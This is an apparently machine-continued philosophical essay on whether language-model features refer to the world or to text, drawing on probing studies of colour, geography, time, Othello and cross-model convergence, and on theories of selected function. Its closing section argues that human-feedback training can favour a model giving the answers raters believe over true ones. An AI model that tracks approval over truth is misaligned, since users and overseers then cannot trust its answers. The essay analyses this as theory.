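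Søgaard (2025) develops this idea in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishing *inferential* semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another, from *referential* semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world or to some representation of it. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle is an example of inferential semantics. Søgaard's evidence that models learn referential semantics comes partly from translation. If "cat" lies among word vectors learned from English roughly where "gato" lies among those learned from Spanish, a computer can line up the two sets and read translations off the nearest neighbours. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries this way without giving the computer any translated words to start from. Søgaard argues that this would have been impossible if the models had learned only inferential semantics.

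That conclusion seems too strong, since similar patterns of word use in the two languages could again explain the match. Søgaard also cites studies that go beyond text by matching language models' vectors with those of image-recognition systems and with recordings of brain activity. But Søgaard calls a match with some representation of the world *weak* referential semantics, reserves *strong* referential semantics for reference to the world itself, and makes the empirical claim only for the weak kind. Brain activity is a link in the chain from cats to text, so even a perfect match with it would leave open whether the cat feature is about cats or about how people perceive and think of them.

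### Newman's objection

Correspondences are also very easy to find. Someone could pair a model's vectors at random with the same number of pebbles, then invent a relation that holds between two pebbles whenever their paired vectors are close together. The pairing preserves the structure of the vectors by definition, so the model's states correspond to the pebbles.

The mathematician Max Newman made this objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), he relied on a theorem that *Is Structure Not Enough* explains. If a collection has the right number of members for a given structure, there is a system of relations among them with that structure. Saying that the world has a certain structure therefore tells us almost nothing, because the only thing left to discover is how many things it contains.

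Søgaard replies that the objection doesn't apply to language models, because the relation among their states is already fixed. It is *cosine distance*, which depends on the angle between two vectors. But someone could still invent a relation among the things the states are supposed to represent, as the pebbles show. Søgaard therefore also requires the relations to be interpretable, which excludes the pebbles. Some of the relations must correspond to recognisable ones, such as distance in time or being a kind of something.

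Three points are still too few to show much, even if we use ordinary distances for both the vectors and the places. Any three places whose distances from one another all differ will match $a$, $b$ and $c$ if we pair them in the right order. Larger sets are much less likely to match by chance. Ten places form 45 pairs, which can be ranked by distance in about $10^{56}$ ways, while there are only about 3.6 million ways to pair ten places with ten vectors. Geometry rules out some of those rankings, but an accidental match would still be very unlikely.

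So a large match between recognisable relations is probably no coincidence. But the same is true of a match with "often appears in the same sentences as", which is also a recognisable relation.

### Using the correspondence

The usual fix is to require that the system *exploit* the correspondence, meaning that its use of the correspondence helps explain its success. Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides this requirement into two conditions. *Causal sensitivity* requires that the relation among the internal states affect later processing. *Success relevance* requires that the system do better at its task because those states correspond to the things in question.

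Shea illustrates the first condition with the colour of neurons. Suppose a person's neurons differ slightly in hue, and can be matched with nearby objects so that the differences in hue mirror a relation among the objects. The hues still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

For the second condition, Williams imagines that distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain might well respond to the distances among its activity patterns. But the asteroids are irrelevant to whether the frog catches prey, so they don't explain its success.

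Place cells in a rat's hippocampus plausibly meet both conditions. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another. On several models of route planning, activity can also run from cell to cell without the rat moving, and the rat uses this to find the shortest way to a goal. The connections among the cells affect which route the rat chooses (causal sensitivity), and the route gets the rat to its food because those connections mirror which places are close together (success relevance).

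The example also suggests how exploitation could pick out a distal content. Neighbouring places often look alike, so the connections among place cells may partly match similarities among views, which are nearer to the cells in the causal chain than the places are. But a short route saves the rat time because the places along it are close together, whether or not they look alike.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, make success relevance more precise by treating it as a causal relation between how closely an internal structure resembles its target and how well the system performs. Resemblance is causally relevant if changing it would change performance, provided the effect comes through the resemblance and not by some other route. They add that this relation holds only within a certain range. A map that showed every blade of grass would be too complicated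 to use, and a model that copies every quirk of its data predicts new cases badly.

Language models show some causal sensitivity of the right kind. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added that vector while the model was processing other countries, "China" often became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". In 37% of cases, adding the vector had no effect. Williams suggests, somewhat speculatively, that the model might compute the step from France to Paris and then apply it to Poland.

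Strengthening a cat feature shows that the feature affects the reply, but not that the model uses the distance between its cat and dog features. To test that, an experiment would have to change how the features are arranged.

Søgaard thinks that language models meet Shea's conditions. They use relations among vectors to draw inferences, and several studies found that models perform better when their structure is more similar to that of models in other languages or to databases of facts. Shea also requires the correspondence to play an *unmediated* role in explaining success, meaning that it doesn't explain success merely by way of some other correspondence. The philosopher Frances Egan objects, as Søgaard reports, that what counts as unmediated seems to depend on which explanation we find simplest. That is awkward here, because we would need this requirement to determine whether the content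 is about text or the world. We can't determine this from the studies, since models in other languages and databases of facts reflect both what people have written and what the world is like.

### Colours and colour words

Williams's own argument shows why this matters. Researchers have found that models' states for colour words partly mirror the similarities among the colours. Even if the match is real and too close to be luck, it could still be a side effect.

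People use "turquoise" and "navy" in partly similar contexts, and both in different contexts from "orange". Patterns of word use may therefore mirror the similarities among colours. A model trained to predict words has an obvious use for those patterns. If its states mirror word use, and word use mirrors colour, then its states will mirror colour as well:

$$V(v_i,v_j)\iff W(w_i,w_j)\iff H(c_i,c_j)$$

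Here $w_i$ is the word matched with state $v_i$, and $c_i$ is the colour that the word names. $W$ is a relation among patterns of word use, and $H$ is a relation among colours. Anyone who compared only the states with the colours would find a correspondence between them, even if the model exploited only the correspondence between states and words. Williams is suggesting that the model might capture only statistical relations among some important groups of words, not that it memorises its training text.

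The distality problem also arises for structural correspondence. The candidates for content are now two structures, the relations among animals and the relations among the words people use for them, rather than two causes, such as a cat and the word "cat". The world shapes the text, and the text shapes the model, so the structure in the text is nearer to the model.

The argument also applies to experiments that scramble a model's colour vectors. Scrambling weakens the vectors' match with both colours and word use. If the model's answers get worse, the weaker match with word use may be the reason, so by Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's standard, the result doesn't show that the match with colours was causally relevant.

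Williams leaves open whether text-only models represent anything other than text. A model might use the actual capitals of countries even when its task is to predict words. Asked to write in the style of someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the right capital and then replace it with a wrong one. Or it could rely directly on which city names usually follow which country names. What counts as success depends on how developers trained the model, but settling what counts as success wouldn't settle which method the model uses.

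### Does a shared structure leave anything to decide?

One might reply that if text and the world share a structure, it makes no difference which of them the model represents. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) takes a related view, drawing on the linguist Witold Mańczak. It argues that a language model should be tested on whether it has mastered the relations within its text, and that we don't dismiss a theorem-proving program because it can't understand the philosophical basis of set theory. This test is a reasonable way to judge performance, but it doesn't determine what the model's states are about, because a model could pass it whether they were about text or about the world.

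Even a perfect structural match between colours and colour words would not make their contents the same. If a developer builds two towns from one street plan, a map of the first town also fits the second. But if the first town then closes a road, the map becomes wrong about that town and stays right about the other. Similarly, states that represented colours would be wrong in different circumstances from states that represented colour words.

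The structures differ. Williams expects "Australia" to appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", even though Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. Williams proposes an experiment that uses such differences to test which correspondence a model relies on.

A difference from one structure in the world isn't enough to show that a model mirrors text, however, because the world contains many structures. Consider which of three animals is closest to a cat:

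| Relation | Closest to a cat among lion, dog and fox |
|---|---|
| Shared ancestry | lion |
| Body size | fox |
| Living in people's homes | dog |
| Appearing in similar sentences | probably dog |

If a model's cat feature lies closest to its dog feature, that arrangement could match either how people write about animals or which animals people live with, but it doesn't match ancestry.

The reverse inference also fails, because a match between two kinds of data need not come from the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that much of the structure we find across languages and kinds of data reflects how people represent things. It mainly argues against the claim that shared structure reveals *fundamental* reality, and a feature can be about cats even if cats aren't fundamental. But human thought, which lies between the text and the animals, remains a candidate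 for what the feature is about.

A state might be about both text and the world. Suppose a printer makes an exact copy of an old chart, and a sailor uses the copy to avoid rocks. If the old chart left out a rock, the new one is accurate as a copy but wrong as a guide for the sailor. A model's states could likewise have one content when it predicts what people will write and another when it answers a question of fact.

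This works only if the two contents stay separate. If the states had a single content, *the structure of the text or the structure of the world*, a match with either would make them correct, and the disjunction problem would return. If they have two contents, a model that links Nigeria with Lagos as its capital can be right about what people tend to write and wrong about Nigeria. Williams's example of the bad geographer suggests another way to have both, in which one set of states represents the actual capitals and a later set represents what the writer would probably say.

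## How far model geometry matches colour, space and game boards

Williams suspects that the match between models and colours is a by-product of how people use colour words. Researchers can test part of this by building vectors from word statistics alone and checking whether they match the colours as well as the language model does. If they do, word statistics are enough to explain the language model's match. If the language model does better, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may only have found subtler patterns in the words.

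### Eighteen colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, ran this control in the colour study that Williams discusses. They started with 330 colour samples that 51 speakers of American English had named. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space whose axes are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in CIELAB corresponds to how different they look to people. For each of the 18 most common colour words, such as "violet", they found the average position of the samples that people called by that word.

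They then took activations for these 18 words from three language models of the time: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. To reduce the influence of other words, they put every colour word into the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is violet". One test compared the order of similarities. If violet is closer to purple than to olive in CIELAB, it should be closer to purple in the activations too. The score is Kendall's $\tau$:

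$$\tau=\frac{\text{comparisons in the same order}-\text{comparisons in the opposite order}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

BERT's best layer reached a $\tau$ of 0.24, which means that about 62% of comparisons agreed and 38% disagreed. In a second test, the researchers trained a linear map from activations to positions in CIELAB. They scored it by the share of variation it explained, minus the share it explained after they shuffled the colours.

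| Source of the vectors | Order of similarities ($\tau$) | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Counts of words up to three places away | 0.17 | 0.71 |

FastText is a *static embedding*, meaning it gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it. On the first test it did as well as the language models, and better than BERT's average layer, which scored 0.19. On the second it did only slightly worse. Word statistics were therefore enough to produce most of the match, although Abdou and colleagues describe BERT as markedly better than simple word counts.

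Other results also suggest that word use affects the match. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched CIELAB less well, and words that more often modify a noun matched it better. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. The researchers suggest that this is because objects people care about tend to have warm colours, which affects how people talk about them.

CIELAB describes how colours look to people, so, like recordings of brain activity, it can't separate colours from human perception of them. But learning about colour through language doesn't seem to rule out thinking about colour. Abdou and colleagues cite research showing that people blind from birth have a striking understanding of which colours are similar. It would be odd if their thoughts were only about words, though unlike text-trained models, they have plenty of other contact with coloured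 things.

### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from the Llama-2 and Pythia models. They collected the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, along with smaller-scale sets of places, artworks and news headlines. They ran each one through a model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the location or date.

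Each probe's score is its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On names they had not seen, probes on the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, 0.75 for the dates of headlines, and only 0.36 for places within New York City, most of which are obscure.

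Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the geography in their map could come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose a model has a feature for each country but doesn't represent where the countries are. A probe could still learn from its training labels to put everything in France at the centre of France, and the resulting map would look good.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right position relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position. For a place in the missing country, on average 16% of all predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did, compared with 7% when the country was included in training and 50% for random guessing. They call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned some geography.

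They cited earlier work that recovered rough maps from word statistics, but they did not run static embeddings on their own data. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz did so. The simplest version averages the static vectors of the words in each name. A stronger version uses vectors for Wikipedia articles, learned from the words around links to each article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares both with language models on the same places and people:

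| What the probe reads | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors nearly match Llama-2 on dates and come fairly close on places by $R^2$, though their typical error is about three times as large. They also have an unfair advantage, because each one belongs to a place or person that someone has already identified, while the language model has to infer from the name which London or Washington is meant.

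Much of Llama-2's lead over averaged word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96 on latitude, higher than Llama-2. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. Word associations could plausibly supply the right country, because places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions. Even spelling helps, since the names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt".

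The activations do contain some geographic detail within countries. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a place's country could predict and trained a new probe on the rest. Its within-country correlations were higher, at 0.55 and 0.53. They fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what static vectors could predict. The static vectors therefore lack most of this detail, although it might still come from subtler patterns of wording.

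When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, the probes did worse than guessing the average position, whether they used static vectors or Llama-2. This is a harsher test than leaving out one country. The largest model in the comparison has only 7 billion parameters, so newer models might do better.

The same control matters for tests that leave out a key word, such as describing a cat as a "whiskered pet that chases mice". Barenholtz applied it to stories in which a character feels one of twelve emotions that the story never names. Averaged static vectors picked the right emotion between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Removing the word "cat" from a passage also leaves the words that usually appear with it, and a cat feature could respond to those words.

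### How word statistics come to contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why such maps appear. Their simplest example is the months of the year, which language models arrange in a circle. Let $M_{ij}$ measure how much more often months $i$ and $j$ appear near each other than chance would predict. Suppose this depends only on how far apart the months are, so that March and May have the same value as October and December. Write $C(d)$ for the value $d$ months ahead, where $C(d)=C(12-d)$ because the year wraps around. Then

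$$\sum_{j}M_{ij}\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12}=\lambda\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\qquad \lambda=\sum_{d=0}^{11}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}$$

We can show this by replacing $j$ with $i+d$ and expanding the cosine. The sine terms cancel because months equally far ahead and behind have the same value. So multiplying the table $M$ by a cosine wave that repeats once a year returns the same wave, scaled by $\lambda$. The same holds for the sine wave.

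Static embeddings learn the patterns with the largest values of $\lambda$. If months appear together less often the further apart they are, the once-a-year waves come first among the patterns that distinguish months. Apart from a constant, each month then gets the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\lambda}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\right)$$

These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove the result for static embeddings and find similar geometry in large language models. A version of the theory which assumes that how often two US states appear together depends on the distance between them also roughly predicts the arrangement of states found in both kinds of model.

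The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. The researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics and excluded "May", which has other meanings. The other months still formed a circle in the right order. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, so these words carry enough information to reconstruct the calendar.

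This explanation relies on word statistics, but the seasons help shape those statistics. "Ski" appears near "December" partly because people ski in winter. Models learn the structure of the year through such patterns, so showing that a model's geometry comes from text doesn't show that the geometry is about text.

Text can also yield a map of a place that doesn't exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A map recovered from text could therefore match real geography or only what somebody wrote about a place.

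### Changing a location and finding a capital

To test whether Llama-2 uses the information their probes could read, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights aligned with the probes' directions. Fixing one "time neuron" in Llama-2-7B at different values changed the decade the model predicted when it completed sentences saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19". Switching off one "space neuron" harmed its predictions of climate codes most, and switching off another often made it worse at predicting the word "Europe". The model therefore uses these neurons, at least for predicting text.

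Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to change how two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, represent a city's location. They first trained a probe to predict coordinates from the activations. They then adjusted the activations in small steps to move the probe's prediction towards the city's true position or away from it. A separate classifier predicted the city's country from the model's last layer. In GPT-Neo, this classifier became more accurate when the probe's prediction moved towards the true position and less accurate when it moved away, while random changes to the activations had no effect.

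The researchers also moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer. When GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence about which country a city is in, moving the activations towards the true coordinates raised its accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Moving them away reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so more accurate activations could not help much. The fall to near zero might also be because 80 steps in the wrong direction damaged the activations more generally.

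Random and reversed changes are useful controls, but Chen and colleagues did not control for text statistics. If activations for South American cities also reflect words such as "Spanish" and "peso", moving Tokyo's activation towards that of Buenos Aires may bring in those associations along with the location, and the scores for Argentina would rise whether or not it does.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied a relation between facts instead of a position on a map. In their experiment, mentioned above, adding one vector turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing". They took the vector from GPT2-Medium while it was answering a question about Poland, then inserted it into the model's later layers while the model was repeating "table mug free China", a meaningless phrase that gave no hint that capitals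 were relevant.

On average, the correct capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place in the model's ranking of possible next words, and it came first for 21% of countries. There was no effect in 37% of cases, perhaps because some countries are only weakly associated with their capitals. For US states, there was no effect in only 20% of cases. The effect on capitals was weaker in another model, GPT-J.

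Merullo and colleagues found that a similar operation turns "brown" into "Brown" and present-tense verbs into past-tense ones. The relation between "brown" and "Brown" is one between pieces of text, so we can't tell from the mechanism whether the model links Poland with its capital or the word "Poland" with the word "Warsaw".

Merullo and colleagues compared language models with static embeddings only qualitatively. Both support similar vector arithmetic, and both struggle with relations that are not one-to-one, such as the link between a country and its official language. This resemblance makes it more plausible that the language models' arithmetic relies on patterns of word use.

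### A board that the moves determine

Board games allow a stricter test, because researchers know everything about the situation that produced the text. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves such as "A4". They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. As a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a version trained on legal moves chosen at random, so the data contained no strategy to copy.

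Li and colleagues found that probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations. They then edited the activations to encode a different board, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the new board. The follow-up showed that linear probes are enough to read the board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar board features, which the researchers matched to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

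Static embeddings are a much weaker alternative explanation for game boards than for places or colours, because an average of fixed vectors ignores order, and the same moves in a different order can produce a different board. The edits also show that the model computes its next move from something organised like a board, which a probe alone cannot show.

However, the moves determine an Othello board completely, while ordinary text doesn't determine the world. After Black's first move, for example, there are always four black discs and one white disc, and anyone who knows the rules can work out where they are. If $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $Y$ is known, then

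$$H(\text{board}\mid\text{moves})=0,\qquad H(\text{animal on the lawn}\mid\text{gardener's sentence})>0$$

The moves in an Othello game, together with the rules, determine the board rather than report it, so nobody can misreport the board the way the gardener misreported the fox. If the model's internal state is wrong about the board, it is therefore also wrong about what follows from the moves. The randomly generated games had no physical board, only a program that chose legal moves. What the model learned can be described as a fact about a board or as a complicated fact about a sequence of symbols.

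Othello-GPT is strong evidence that predicting the next token can teach a model more than which symbols tend to appear together. But someone who thinks the cat feature is about text can accept this evidence and still say that the board, unlike a cat, is a hidden structure in the text.

### Do different models converge on the same world?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that as neural networks improve, their activations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. In their view, a photograph of a cat and a sentence about the cat are two partial views of the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea by treating brain activity as a third view.

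The main evidence comes from comparing which items two models treat as similar. For each captioned photograph, take the $k$ photographs that a vision model places nearest to it, and the $k$ captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. The *mutual nearest-neighbour* score is the average overlap between these lists:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big|N_k^{\text{vision}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\big|}{k}$$

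Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$, and $n$ is the number of items. If three of the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a sleeping cat are the same in both models, that item scores 0.3. Huh and colleagues used $k=10$ and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, so two unrelated models would score about $10/1023$, or 0.01, by chance. The researchers found that language models that predicted text better had higher scores.

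*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that this trend weakens as the collection grows towards a million images. One likely reason is that a small collection tests only coarse agreement. If it contains few cats, the nearest neighbours of a sleeping cat will include other animals, and the two models can agree just by separating animals from buildings. In a much larger collection, all ten nearest neighbours might be sleeping cats, so the models would have to agree on finer details.

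Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making models wider or deeper can raise similarity scores even without greater agreement. Depth can matter because researchers often compare many pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer models allow 1,600, so the best score is likely to be higher by chance. To correct for such effects, they randomly shuffled which inputs were paired and used the resulting scores as a baseline. Most of the apparent convergence in the models' overall structure then disappeared.

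Agreement about which items are close neighbours survived, but not agreement about the distances between them. Two models might both put a lion and a dog nearest to a cat, while one places the dog much farther away than the other does. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures behind this contrast differ in what they compare as well as in scale, and tries to separate these two differences. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the rival hypotheses rest on measures of different strength, applied in different settings. It is therefore too early to say exactly how much structure the models share.

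Shuffling the pairs tests whether the agreement is more than chance, but not whether text statistics could account for it. A text-statistics control would replace the language model with static vectors for the captions. If those vectors agreed with the vision model almost as well, word associations would be nearly enough to explain the shared neighbourhoods.

Even agreement well above that level could come from shared human data. Two language models trained on much of the same text may agree because of that text, so their agreement adds little evidence. Agreement with a vision model is more independent evidence, because a photograph of the gardener's fox shows a fox whatever the gardener believes. But people choose what to photograph, and caption writers have usually seen the picture. Photographs from automatic wildlife cameras would remove the photographer's choices, although the language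 model would still have learned from human writing.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that the Platonic hypothesis needs a criterion for what determines a state's content before a correlation can support a claim about representation. On this view, a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to examine how the model uses its states to perform its tasks.

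## What training selects a feature to do

Whether a state helps a system succeed depends on what counts as success. For a frog, evolution seems to settle this, since frogs that caught flies did better than frogs that missed them. For a language model, the obvious substitute is training. Many philosophers tie a state's content to its *selected function*, the effect for which evolution, learning or training kept or strengthened the state.

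### Pumping and thumping

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. Animals have hearts today because past hearts pumped blood, and the sound is a side effect. The philosopher Larry Wright gave an early definition of function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out: the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. This is too broad. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it conducts the current, but conducting electricity is not its function. Later definitions therefore usually require a process of selection.

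Functions allow for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. Similarly, if a person's cat state has the function of responding to cats, the state is wrong when a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street triggers it.

Appealing to functions may also explain how a state can have distal content. Williams, following Shea, describes frogs that snap at little black flying things. The habit lasted because those things were flies, or were nutritious, so the outcome that explains it is out in the world, even though the frog has only the pattern of light on its retina to go on. This gives a reason to look beyond the nearest cause, though Dretske's magnetic bacteria show that it doesn't fully solve the distality problem.

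### Gradient descent as selection

Shea describes three processes that can stabilise a disposition because of its past effects: natural selection, helping an individual to survive, and learning from feedback. *Gradient descent*, which adjusts a model's weights during training, resembles learning from feedback.

In pretraining, the feedback is a number called the *loss*, which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Each step changes every weight $w$ slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss $L$:

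$$L=-\ln P(\text{next token}\mid\text{text so far}),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If a weight affects the output only through the cat feature's activation $a$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial w}$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial a$ measures how a slightly more active cat feature would have changed the loss on this passage. Suppose the text is "The Siamese arched its back and" and the next word is "hissed". If a more active cat feature would have made "hissed" more probable, the training step strengthens the connections that activate the feature.

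Selection may not need a population of rivals, some of which die out. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Garson's proposal that keeping some things and not others can count as selection even if nothing reproduces. Garson had changes in the brain in mind, but gradient descent seems to qualify too, since it preserves connections that reduce the loss and alters those that increase it.

These formulas contain only tokens, activations and weights. Cats affect them only through what people wrote. When the gardener writes about "the cat on my lawn", an active cat feature helps predict the rest of the story equally well whether the animal was a cat or a fox. Williams makes the general point that pretraining cannot detect when the most likely continuation of a text is false. Flies feed frogs, but pretraining sustains a feature because it helps predict tokens. The reasoning that gives the frog's state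 a distal content therefore seems to give the cat feature a textual one.

### Two conditions for referential grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version February 2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can take a model further than this. Their subject is *referential grounding*, the relation between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. They distinguish it from other relations called grounding, such as links between words and sensory images, because those connect representations only with other representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

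Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions:

1. *Information*: the state stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing, however indirect.
2. *Selection*: a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the information condition easy to meet. People can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, just as they can think about Napoleon. The selection condition is harder to meet because a model's immediate function, which they call its *proximate* function, is to predict tokens. They argue that training can also give a model *ultimate* functions, such as describing the world accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens.

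Their main argument concerns a hypothetical case of fine-tuning in which judges rank pairs of answers solely by truthfulness. A method called *direct preference optimisation* then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. States that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about the facts. The model can still make mistakes, since having a function doesn't guarantee performing it.

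*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objected to an earlier version of this argument. It argued that because pretraining makes models so capable, it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that capability and content are separate matters, since simple animals can have states with content and a system could produce impressive output without any. That seems right, though it leaves open which of a model's many states fine-tuning selects.

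They argue more tentatively that pretraining may be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe the world than there are states of the world. Suppose a text expresses 100 facts about cats, each in any of 1,000 sentence patterns. Memorising every sentence takes 100,000 entries, while storing the facts and the patterns separately takes only 1,100. Training should therefore favour states that track whatever underlies the sentences. This is plausible for Othello-GPT, where the board underlies the moves. But a sentence about cats depends most immediately on what its writer believes, and the same saving is available for 100 claims about dragons. Efficiency therefore explains why the cat feature would track more than wording, but not why it would track cats themselves rather than what people say about them.

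Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary task about the world. In one experiment they cite, the prompt gave examples that paired colour words with positions in a colour space, and the model had to continue the pattern. They think processing such a prompt can select activations that suit the task. But nothing checks the model's answer against the colours before the processing ends, so it is unclear why this would count as selection for accuracy about colours rather than for fitting the examples.

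Neither of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions directly settles the distality problem. A cat feature carries information about cats and about talk of cats, and training may have favoured it for both. These two possible contents imply different mistakes, as the gardener's fox shows, so we have to choose between them to explain the model's errors. That remains true if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations, though they think doing so makes traditional worries about determinate content misguided.

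### When the capital moves

Williams gives an example in which whether a model makes an error depends on its task. Suppose that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has not spread, so most people still complete the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has not been retrained, so it also completes the sentence with "Warsaw". This output is still correct if the task is to predict what people write, but it is now wrong if the task is to answer a question about Poland.

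Suppose 95% of writers still put "Warsaw" and the rest put "Kraków". A model that gives those same probabilities has an average loss of

$$-(0.95\ln 0.95+0.05\ln 0.05)\approx 0.20$$

A better-informed model that gives "Kraków" 95% has an average loss of about 2.85. Further pretraining on this text would therefore push that model back towards the wrong city.

Fine-tuning for truth should do the opposite, but that depends on who decides what is true. The table adds raters to Williams's example:

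| Task | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what most people write | succeeds | fails |
| Name the capital of Poland | fails | succeeds |
| Satisfy raters who have not heard the news | succeeds | fails |

On a historical theory, the capital's later move from Warsaw can't show which task the model has. During training, Warsaw was the capital, people wrote that it was, and raters believed it, so all three tasks favoured the same answer. To find out what training selected for, one has to look at questions on which the tasks disagreed at the time and see which answers training favoured.

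The choice of task also affects how we should interpret experiments. Chen and colleagues changed how two models represented the locations of cities and measured whether the models still named the right countries. Williams points out that neither model had learned from human feedback. If pretraining gave them only the task of predicting text, the experiment should have measured how probable their answers were, not whether they were true.

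### What raters reward

Human raters can reward only answers they believe are true. Suppose they are right about 95 questions out of 100. A model that always gives the true answer earns their approval on 95, while a model that always gives the answer they believe earns it on all 100. So if a model can distinguish what raters believe from what is true, training will favour states that track what raters believe.

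Training thus adds a second causal chain, which runs from the world to the reward:

fact → rater's belief → rating → reward model's score → change in weights

The *reward model* is a separate network that learns from a sample of ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Williams describes, its scores then replace the raters' own. (Direct preference optimisation does not use a separate reward model.) The distality problem therefore also arises for the model's outputs, since one could say that training selects the cat feature for its contribution to true answers, to answers that raters believe, or to answers that score well.

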